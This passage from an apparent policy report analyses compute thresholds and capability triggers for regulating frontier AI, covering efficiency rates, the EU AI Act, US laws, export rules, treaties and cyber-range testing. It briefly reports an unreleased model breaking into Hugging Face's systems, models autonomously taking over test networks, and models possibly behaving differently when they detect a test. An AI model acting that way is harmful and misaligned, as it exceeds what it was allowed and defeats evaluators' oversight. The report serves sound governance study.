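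Experiments support part of this argument. Gundlach and colleagues, whose retraining study gave about 2.1x per year, attribute 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the two changes that Byrnes sets aside. They also found that small improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7x improvement over the older LSTM design, but the combined model achieved 7.9x. The yearly rate also depends on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" transformers, which use only part of the network at a time, improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but by zero relative to an ordinary transformer, because its advantage over that design stays at 2x.

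If efficiency gains depend on scale, progress should slow when training runs stop growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the same experiments, finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, or 1.9x per year, with nearly all of that gain coming from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would stay effective longer than a rate of 3x per year implies. However, the evidence concerns prediction error in pre-training and is of little use for estimating gains from distillation or later training.

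In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory. They use the length of the software tasks that models can complete to estimate progress at about 3.5x per year. In their model, new methods come from experiments that need compute, so if growth in compute halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too. They assume that the bottleneck is compute, not researchers' labour, though automated research could change that.

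Prices can be used to check these estimates without guessing how much compute a secretive developer used. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running models that achieve a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x per year from April 2024 to November 2025. For open-weight models, whose hosts compete hard on price, the decline was about 3x per year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This rate is for running models, not training them, and Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation into smaller models.

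In the same data, prices fell faster for stronger models. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31x per year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7x in the lowest. Together with the GPT-2 example, this suggests that the compute needed for a capability falls fastest soon after the capability appears, when a newly set threshold is supposed to protect against it. The evidence is weak, since one comparison concerns prices and the other rests on Byrnes's guesses.

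### Which rate an index could use

| Source | What falls | Central estimate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, extrapolated from small retrained models | 2.1x | none |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given length of task | 3.5x | 2x to 40x, as Epoch AI lists it |
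| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability score | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI (Scher) | Lowest training compute yet for a benchmark level | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x around an overall guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's review) | All training compute, by judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation to run a model at a given score | 3x | 1.5x to 6.8x |

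More recent work has not narrowed the range. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still found estimates that differ by an order of magnitude, and pooled four of them into a rate of about 2.5x per year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The pooled rate is a poor guide for a threshold because it is meant to measure how efficiently AI can do research tasks, and because it includes an estimate of only 1.1x that deliberately excludes gains that depend on scale.

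Observational data can show that a developer has reached an earlier capability level with less training compute. That smaller amount is an upper bound on the compute required, so a threshold set above it already misses at least one model with that capability. The data can't show the minimum compute required, because many developers keep their training compute secret and some may not be trying to use less. The estimates track prediction error, general benchmarks or software tasks, and none measures a dangerous capability. The compute needed for a model that can help make a biological weapon could fall faster or slower than they suggest.

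About 10x per year is the easiest rate to defend for a threshold meant to keep covering a fixed capability while the industry keeps growing. The usual estimate of 3x describes pre-training before 2024 and leaves out much of what followers now do to catch up. The 60x estimate relies on a single score level with an implausible slope. A rate of 10x lies between the broad frontier estimate of 6x and Scher's median of 16x, and it matches Ho's judgement. A rate nearer 3x would be reasonable under an enforced cap on training runs, although followers could still distil from any strong models already in circulation.

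No rate can be defended for long without new measurements. If the true rate is at either end of Ho's interval, an index set at 10x a year will be off by a factor of 5 within a year. A regulator could lower the threshold tenfold in the first year and then reset it using new measurements. Hernandez and Brown point out that training efficiency is easy to report, because every training run already produces a curve of performance against compute. The regulator could require developers to disclose the compute at which each run passed a fixed set of tests. It would have to keep those tests private and replace them regularly, or developers would tune their models to them and the threshold would fall too fast.

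## Compute thresholds in law and treaty proposals, and how they have been revised

A threshold that falls 10x a year suits a regulator who wants to keep covering a fixed capability, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach it. Most of the advice legislators receive is to raise the threshold instead. Companies and governments ask for this because the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so more models exceed any fixed threshold each year.

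These pressures lead to very different thresholds. A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises 4x a year with the largest training runs reaches 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. If it instead falls 10x a year to keep covering a fixed capability, it reaches 10^23 FLOP, which is 1,600 times lower.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, argues that how a threshold should change depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants early notice of what is coming needs to see only the few models at the frontier. If it instead wants to cover every model at a certain level of capability, it has to lower the threshold over time. The study recommends following the frontier, with a threshold that covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A fixed capability gets harder to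 track as algorithms improve, and a lower threshold would bring in many older models that a small regulator has no time to assess.

A threshold that rises with frontier compute stops covering a fixed capability sooner than a static one does. If the compute a capability requires falls 10x a year while the threshold rises 4x, the ratio of required compute to the threshold falls 40x a year. A capability that starts out requiring ten times the threshold would then fall below it in about seven and a half months, compared with a year if the threshold never moved.

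### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Because the definition is relative, a model can drop out of the class as better ones appear, without becoming less dangerous.

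The amendment clause is less clear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. In the European Commission's text of Article 51, amendments are meant to make the threshold "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it as frontier models use more compute. But the first reason the text gives for an amendment is algorithmic improvement, which is the usual argument for lowering it. The Commission makes such changes by delegated act, a measure it can adopt without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by 44% in three months.

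The compute threshold creates only a presumption, which the Act allows to be corrected in either direction. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's text, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria that include benchmark results and how many people the model reaches. A developer whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

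The two corrections probably won't work equally well, because a developer above the threshold has a strong incentive to contest its status, while one below it has no incentive to report that its model is unusually capable. The Commission or its scientists therefore have to identify such models themselves. The correction for models below the threshold is meant for cases like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP is about 38% of the EU threshold and 4% of the 10^26 FLOP that American rules have used.

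### How many models exceed the threshold

The case for raising the threshold rests mostly on counts of the models that exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. To forecast the totals for the end of 2028, the paper projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 4.1x a year, assigns 30% to 40% of that compute to training models for release, and divides that share among training runs of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

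| Threshold | Models covered | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025 to 2028 | 6 to 35 |

Under either fixed threshold, each year adds more models than the year before. Raising the threshold to 10^26 halves the total for 2028 but doesn't stop the growth. Only the threshold tied to the largest training run gives a regulator a steady workload. The forecast is rough because it draws on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, and because it counts Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe. Erben and colleagues' own projection, for dates up to August 2026, had intervals stretching from 25 to about 2,000 models.

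They nevertheless recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Between reviews, it could stay at a tenth of the largest known run or follow the growth trend of the largest runs, which is less sensitive to a single outlier. With reviews every six months, a regulator would have to set the threshold for runs twice the current size. They saw lowering the threshold as a last resort and preferred to address the spread of older capabilities through other rules.

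In the earlier example, where a dangerous capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP, their proposal removes the whole margin on the first day. That is reasonable for studying new models before anyone else has them, but it works poorly for keeping duties attached to a particular danger.

### The number that did not move

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's (2025) article for the news service MLex, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025.

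In February 2026 the Commission counted the review among its priorities for the year but planned to postpone work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on an internal note. If these are the criteria for designating models below the threshold, the Commission was postponing the part of the system that depends least on compute. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

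The European Parliament and Council then amended the Act itself. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, simplified several parts of it. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the passages that the omnibus changed. Article 51 is not among them, so the threshold remained at 10^25, the number negotiators had agreed in 2023. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

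The regulator had not changed the threshold, even though it had a duty to update it, the power to do so alone, expert advice, and requests from two large governments. One likely reason is that the requests and the evidence conflict. Counting models supports raising the threshold, while algorithmic progress supports lowering it, so keeping it unchanged is easier to defend than either change.

### American thresholds and the revenue test

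President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first AI compute threshold to take effect. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report safety test results and describe how they protected the weights. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and directed the commerce secretary to update these conditions regularly. Neither threshold had changed when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

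In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold that a state agency would have set from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a group of academics to advise on a new approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that any law include a way to update its thresholds, and to replace the metric they use if it stops working.

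SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows part of this advice. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. The legislature must pass another bill to change the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change it.

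New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. Better algorithms do not erode a revenue test as they do a FLOP count, and the test spares universities and start-ups. But SB 53 applies the revenue test in addition to the compute threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside the definition even if it is as capable as models above the threshold and its developer has billions in revenue. The test also exempts from the main duties a well-funded laboratory with little revenue that trains an enormous model and posts the weights, which is the case where a mistake is hardest to undo.

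### Export rules that follow the market

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a different kind of index. Its AI Diffusion Framework restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The rule's cutoff would therefore have risen each time someone released a stronger open model, without any official having to act.

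This is sensible, because guarding a closed model's weights achieves little when anyone can download something better. But by design, the restriction on any given level of capability would have ended as soon as open-weight models matched it, probably less than a year after closed models reached it. The index never operated, because in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

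The United States had much longer experience of indexing export thresholds for computers. During the 1990s it required licences to export machines above a limit set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. (This measures a machine's speed, unlike the FLOP totals in AI rules.) It raised the limit for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, five times in just over six years.

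| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8x |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6x |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4x |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0x |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2x |

The limit grew about 1.7x a year over the whole period, but almost all of the increase came after mid-1999. If it had risen steadily at that rate, it would have reached about 50,000 MTOPS by July 1999, four times the figure officials announced that month.

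Procedure caused some of the delay. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any machine above 2,000 MTOPS. To raise that level, the president had to inform Congress and then wait 180 days. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS level, and Apple used the restriction in its advertising. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure of performance.

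Officials did learn to revise the computer limits every few months, which is encouraging. But they only ever raised them, to keep the rule from covering products that were widely on sale. A machine that needed a licence in 1996 could go to the same civilian buyer without one in 2000, though it was just as useful for weapons research as before. The precedent supports the view that governments can index a threshold to the market. It offers no example of a government lowering a threshold year after year against the interests of its own industry, which would be necessary to keep covering a fixed AI capability.

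### Limits in treaty proposals

Most proposals for international agreements go further than any law by prohibiting training above a limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, so that nobody could improve an old model without limit.

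*How to Catch a GPU* compares this draft with three other proposals that specify numbers: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Two of them also limit the speed of a computing facility, to stop anyone from assembling the computing power for a very large training run.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Facility speed banned above |
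|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, or three years of algorithmic progress at 10x a year. A ban at 10^27 would have stopped no publicly known model in early 2025 and is aimed at much more advanced systems. A ban at 10^24 would prohibit repeating training runs that dozens of developers have already completed. This threshold is below the current frontier to leave room for algorithmic progress, which nobody can reverse.

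The choice of threshold also determines how small a hidden facility could break the rule. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips or more, and detection gets much worse below that size. At a third of peak speed, 10,000 such chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half days and 10^27 FLOP in more than nine years. A ban at 10^24 therefore covers many more of the dangerous models than one at 10^27, but a violator needs far less equipment and time to get around it.

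The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues deals with decay in two ways. It provides for lowering the limits as training methods improve, which changes T in the formula for a threshold's life, and it restricts research that would make training more efficient, which reduces g, the rate of progress. Consider a capability that needs just over 10^24 FLOP, the top of the monitored range, when the treaty takes effect. If training efficiency improved 10x a year and nobody lowered the limits, the compute needed would fall below the monitored range in two years. If the research restrictions cut the rate to 3x, this would take 4.2 years.

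Whether they could cut it that far is unknown, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists the effect of research bans on the falling compute requirement among the questions for future work. The bans would also be difficult to enforce, because an efficient training method can be a few pages of text, which is harder to detect than a data centre using megawatts of power.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

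Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, identify four ways developers can produce a capable model while staying under a training compute threshold. They can fine-tune a smaller model that someone else has trained, reuse components of existing models, enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, or use more computation for each answer. The last method needs no extra training, so changing how regulators count training compute cannot bring it under the rule.

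Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on which compute is counted. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler argue that the regulator should count only the main training run, because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Yet they report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5x to 20x increase in training compute. With such improvements, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 or more.

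Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, take a broader view and would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's weights, with specific exclusions. Training practice had changed since Heim and Koessler wrote. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for later training to improve its reasoning, while the highest share Heim and Koessler had known of for a large model was 14%.

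When a different company reuses a model, regulators must also decide whether the result is a new model. The Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines, which drew on its experts' studies (Joint Research Centre, 2025). A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The shares just mentioned are all well below a third, so a company could add to an open-weight model everything DeepSeek added to make R1, and the guidelines would probably still not treat it as the developer of a new model.

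The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count. If a laboratory distils its own large model into a small one, it knows how much compute went into both, and a regulator can decide whether to add them together. If it trains on the answers of a competitor's closed model, it cannot know how much compute the competitor used. Erben and colleagues recommend calculating compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, but concede that this misses any work done on hardware the developer does not control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, instead covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That closes part of the gap, but it leaves out cheaper distillation, which spreads capabilities fastest.

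### Hooker's objection and the "first filter" reply

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as governments have written them are shortsighted and likely to fail. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. No model in use at the time met the American criterion, so the rule relied on a prediction that new dangers would appear at a certain scale. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale. Models far below either threshold were already causing harm, for instance by leaking private data from their training sets.

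Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. The trend is real but less dramatic when measured in compute, which is what the thresholds use. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has only about a twentieth of the parameters.

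Another of Hooker's objections, that FLOP is too loosely defined to enforce, is now somewhat weaker. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on hardware with those based on a model's size and data, and report that the two usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. An error of that size matters little when compute requirements may fall 10x in a year, and the dispute over which activities to count is harder to resolve.

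Hooker proposes replacing a fixed number with a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, and with an index of risk that combines compute with several other measures. The percentile would always cover some developers, so in that sense the rule wouldn't become obsolete. But it's another index that follows the frontier, so if every developer's models improve, models with last year's most dangerous capability fall below the percentile and are no longer covered. The combined index is more promising for a fixed danger, because it could include what a model can do.

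In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler argue that the essay misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. A threshold used as a first filter only has to pick out models for scrutiny and oblige their developers to investigate the risks. Both the American order and the AI Act mostly worked this way. Better measures of risk exist, including capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for the efficiency of the methods, but they are much harder to obtain. A threshold on effective compute would in principle adjust automatically as methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, also defends thresholds as a trigger for further scrutiny, provided the law includes a way to update them.

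The reply works for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers only have to do some paperwork and testing before the regulator can relax the requirements. It doesn't work for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never undergo the tests that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could present significant risks, and leave them partly to other laws. This gap was small in 2024, when the most capable models were also among the largest. It grows each year as algorithms improve, and grows faster if the threshold rises with the frontier. A regulator that raises the threshold to keep its workload manageable therefore needs another way to find capable models trained with little compute, and the most direct is to test what models can do.

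## Capability triggers and the record of dangerous-capability testing

Capability triggers avoid the difficulties of counting compute, but they depend on good tests. Companies have published such triggers since 2023, and several have fired, so there is now a record of how much warning they provide.

### From threat scenario to protection

A developer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause a catastrophe and what prevents them today. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common subjects. In a typical biological scenario, a small group with some scientific training wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the expertise.

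The developer then sets a capability level, the point at which a model would remove that obstacle. Testing for that level directly would mean letting people try to build a weapon, so testers use substitute tests. For biology, these include questions with expert answers and trials that measure how much a model helps novices. For hacking, they include simulated company networks.

Stand-ins are imperfect and models improve between tests, so the developer leaves a safety margin and acts before a model reaches the level. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's first policy, from 2023, called for tests to leave a margin of 6x in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The company also had to retest after every 4x increase, before a model could use up the margin. If effective compute grows 9x a year, an example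 rate in the current policy, a 6x margin lasts just under ten months. If training runs grow 4x a year and methods improve 10x a year, it lasts less than six months.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, preferably using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Someone with authority then decides whether the model has reached the level, or whether the tests can no longer rule that out. The protections that follow may include tighter security for the weights, filters on the model's answers, limits on who can use it, or a pause in training.

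Algorithmic progress does not weaken a capability trigger the way it weakens a FLOP threshold. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP this year and just under 10^25 next year. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers only the earlier model, while a capability trigger covers both if both developers test properly. But a reassuring test result can become outdated as scaffolds improve.

The capability level also has to stay fixed. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. With these baselines, a model doesn't become acceptable just because rivals have caught up. Meta's framework instead uses a test of how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a plain reading, a dangerous model could fall outside that test once a competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

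### Three company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has been in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company is rewriting it. METR's review covers version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
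| First biological level | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm at severe scale |
| How levels work | A separate threshold for each danger, with planned protections | "High" requires safeguards before release, "Critical" also during development | "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose heightened risk without protections |

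Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for hacking, although an Anthropic model was the first to beat the UK government's test network. OpenAI has the most detailed rule on hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal.

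Retesting schedules have become looser. Anthropic originally retested at least every three months and after every 4x increase in effective compute. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of better ones. Its current policy requires a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also requires such an analysis within 30 days if an internal model significantly raises the risk from misalignment or automated research. METR lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the nine companies whose policies address when or how often to test.

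The company itself makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

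### When triggers have fired

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic has promised to keep them at least this strong.

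OpenAI reached its biological trigger two months later. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company warned in June of a coming biological risk and in July released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. The article also describes an early warning about hacking, as OpenAI's models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In December the company therefore began planning as though every new model could reach High. It released the first model it treated that way in February 2026.

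The next level came about six months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after a few days of internal tests the company could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

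Several tests supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing exploits, but its training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in a browser component, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, shows a large but less complete advance. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

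OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the warning. OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra, kept many tasks paused until they met that standard, and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation it covered. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but much of that delay followed a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

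The trigger therefore delayed the release by weeks at most. It had a larger effect on how OpenAI released Astra. The company trained the model to refuse a larger share of dangerous requests (91.5% in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol) and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

### What the cyber ranges show about warning time

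The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has the clearest public record of how fast a dangerous capability can appear. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help.

| Range | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. May: a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
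| Cooling Tower | Network that includes industrial control systems | April: Mythos Preview failed. May: the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security and no planted way in | Reported 1 December: GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the April range covers a whole attack, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI warned at the time that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May, results had departed so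 far from earlier trends that forecasts had become unreliable.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building AISI's Zero Energy range. They worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, and followed recommended security practice. AISI expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it the first time AISI tested them. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's one unfinished run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median cost of its runs was $168.

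The first success on the weak network came less than eight months before the report on the hardened one. On Zero Energy, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero to 100% between one model and the next, so a regulator who planned to act when models began to succeed occasionally would have received no warning from this range. The result also appeared 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's public release, too late to give the public advance notice of that model's abilities, though AISI may have informed OpenAI privately.

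These results overstate the immediate danger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute ran the models without the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real companies may be harder to attack, although many are surely less well protected than a network designed with government experts. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

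Tests that award partial credit give more warning than tests with a single pass mark. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed about half the steps on average before any model had finished them all. OpenAI's exercise scores rose steeply in late 2025, and the company changed its plans about two months before releasing a model it treated as High. Two months is enough time to prepare filters and restrict access, but very little for a hospital or power company that has to replace old equipment.

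### Where tests fail, and possible remedies

Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy updates that some of its first-year tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps. The 2024 version of its policy required testers to match the effort expected of potential attackers. That is the right standard, but testers have to guess how much effort attackers will make. The current version commits the company only to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

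The number of attempts matters too. If a model's true success rate is one in five, it will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 11% of the time, and testers may conclude that it can't do the task. At $168 a run, an attacker with the same model would succeed after spending $840 on average. Testers can reduce this error by running more attempts and publishing results at several budgets, so others can see whether performance has levelled off.

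Better scaffolds can also raise a model's abilities after testing. Heim and Koessler report gains of 5x to 20x from improvements after pre-training. Anthropic's original margin was 6x, so gains at the low end of that range would nearly exhaust it and most others would exceed it. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024, after finding that its tests could not measure one confidently, and replaced it with a request for informal estimates of future gains. The current policy omits that request. A developer that keeps the weights can retest a model already in use and add protections, but the margin for an open-weight model has to cover every later improvement.

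A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so testers need realistic tasks, evidence from ordinary use, and independent reviewers who know how evaluations can produce misleading results.

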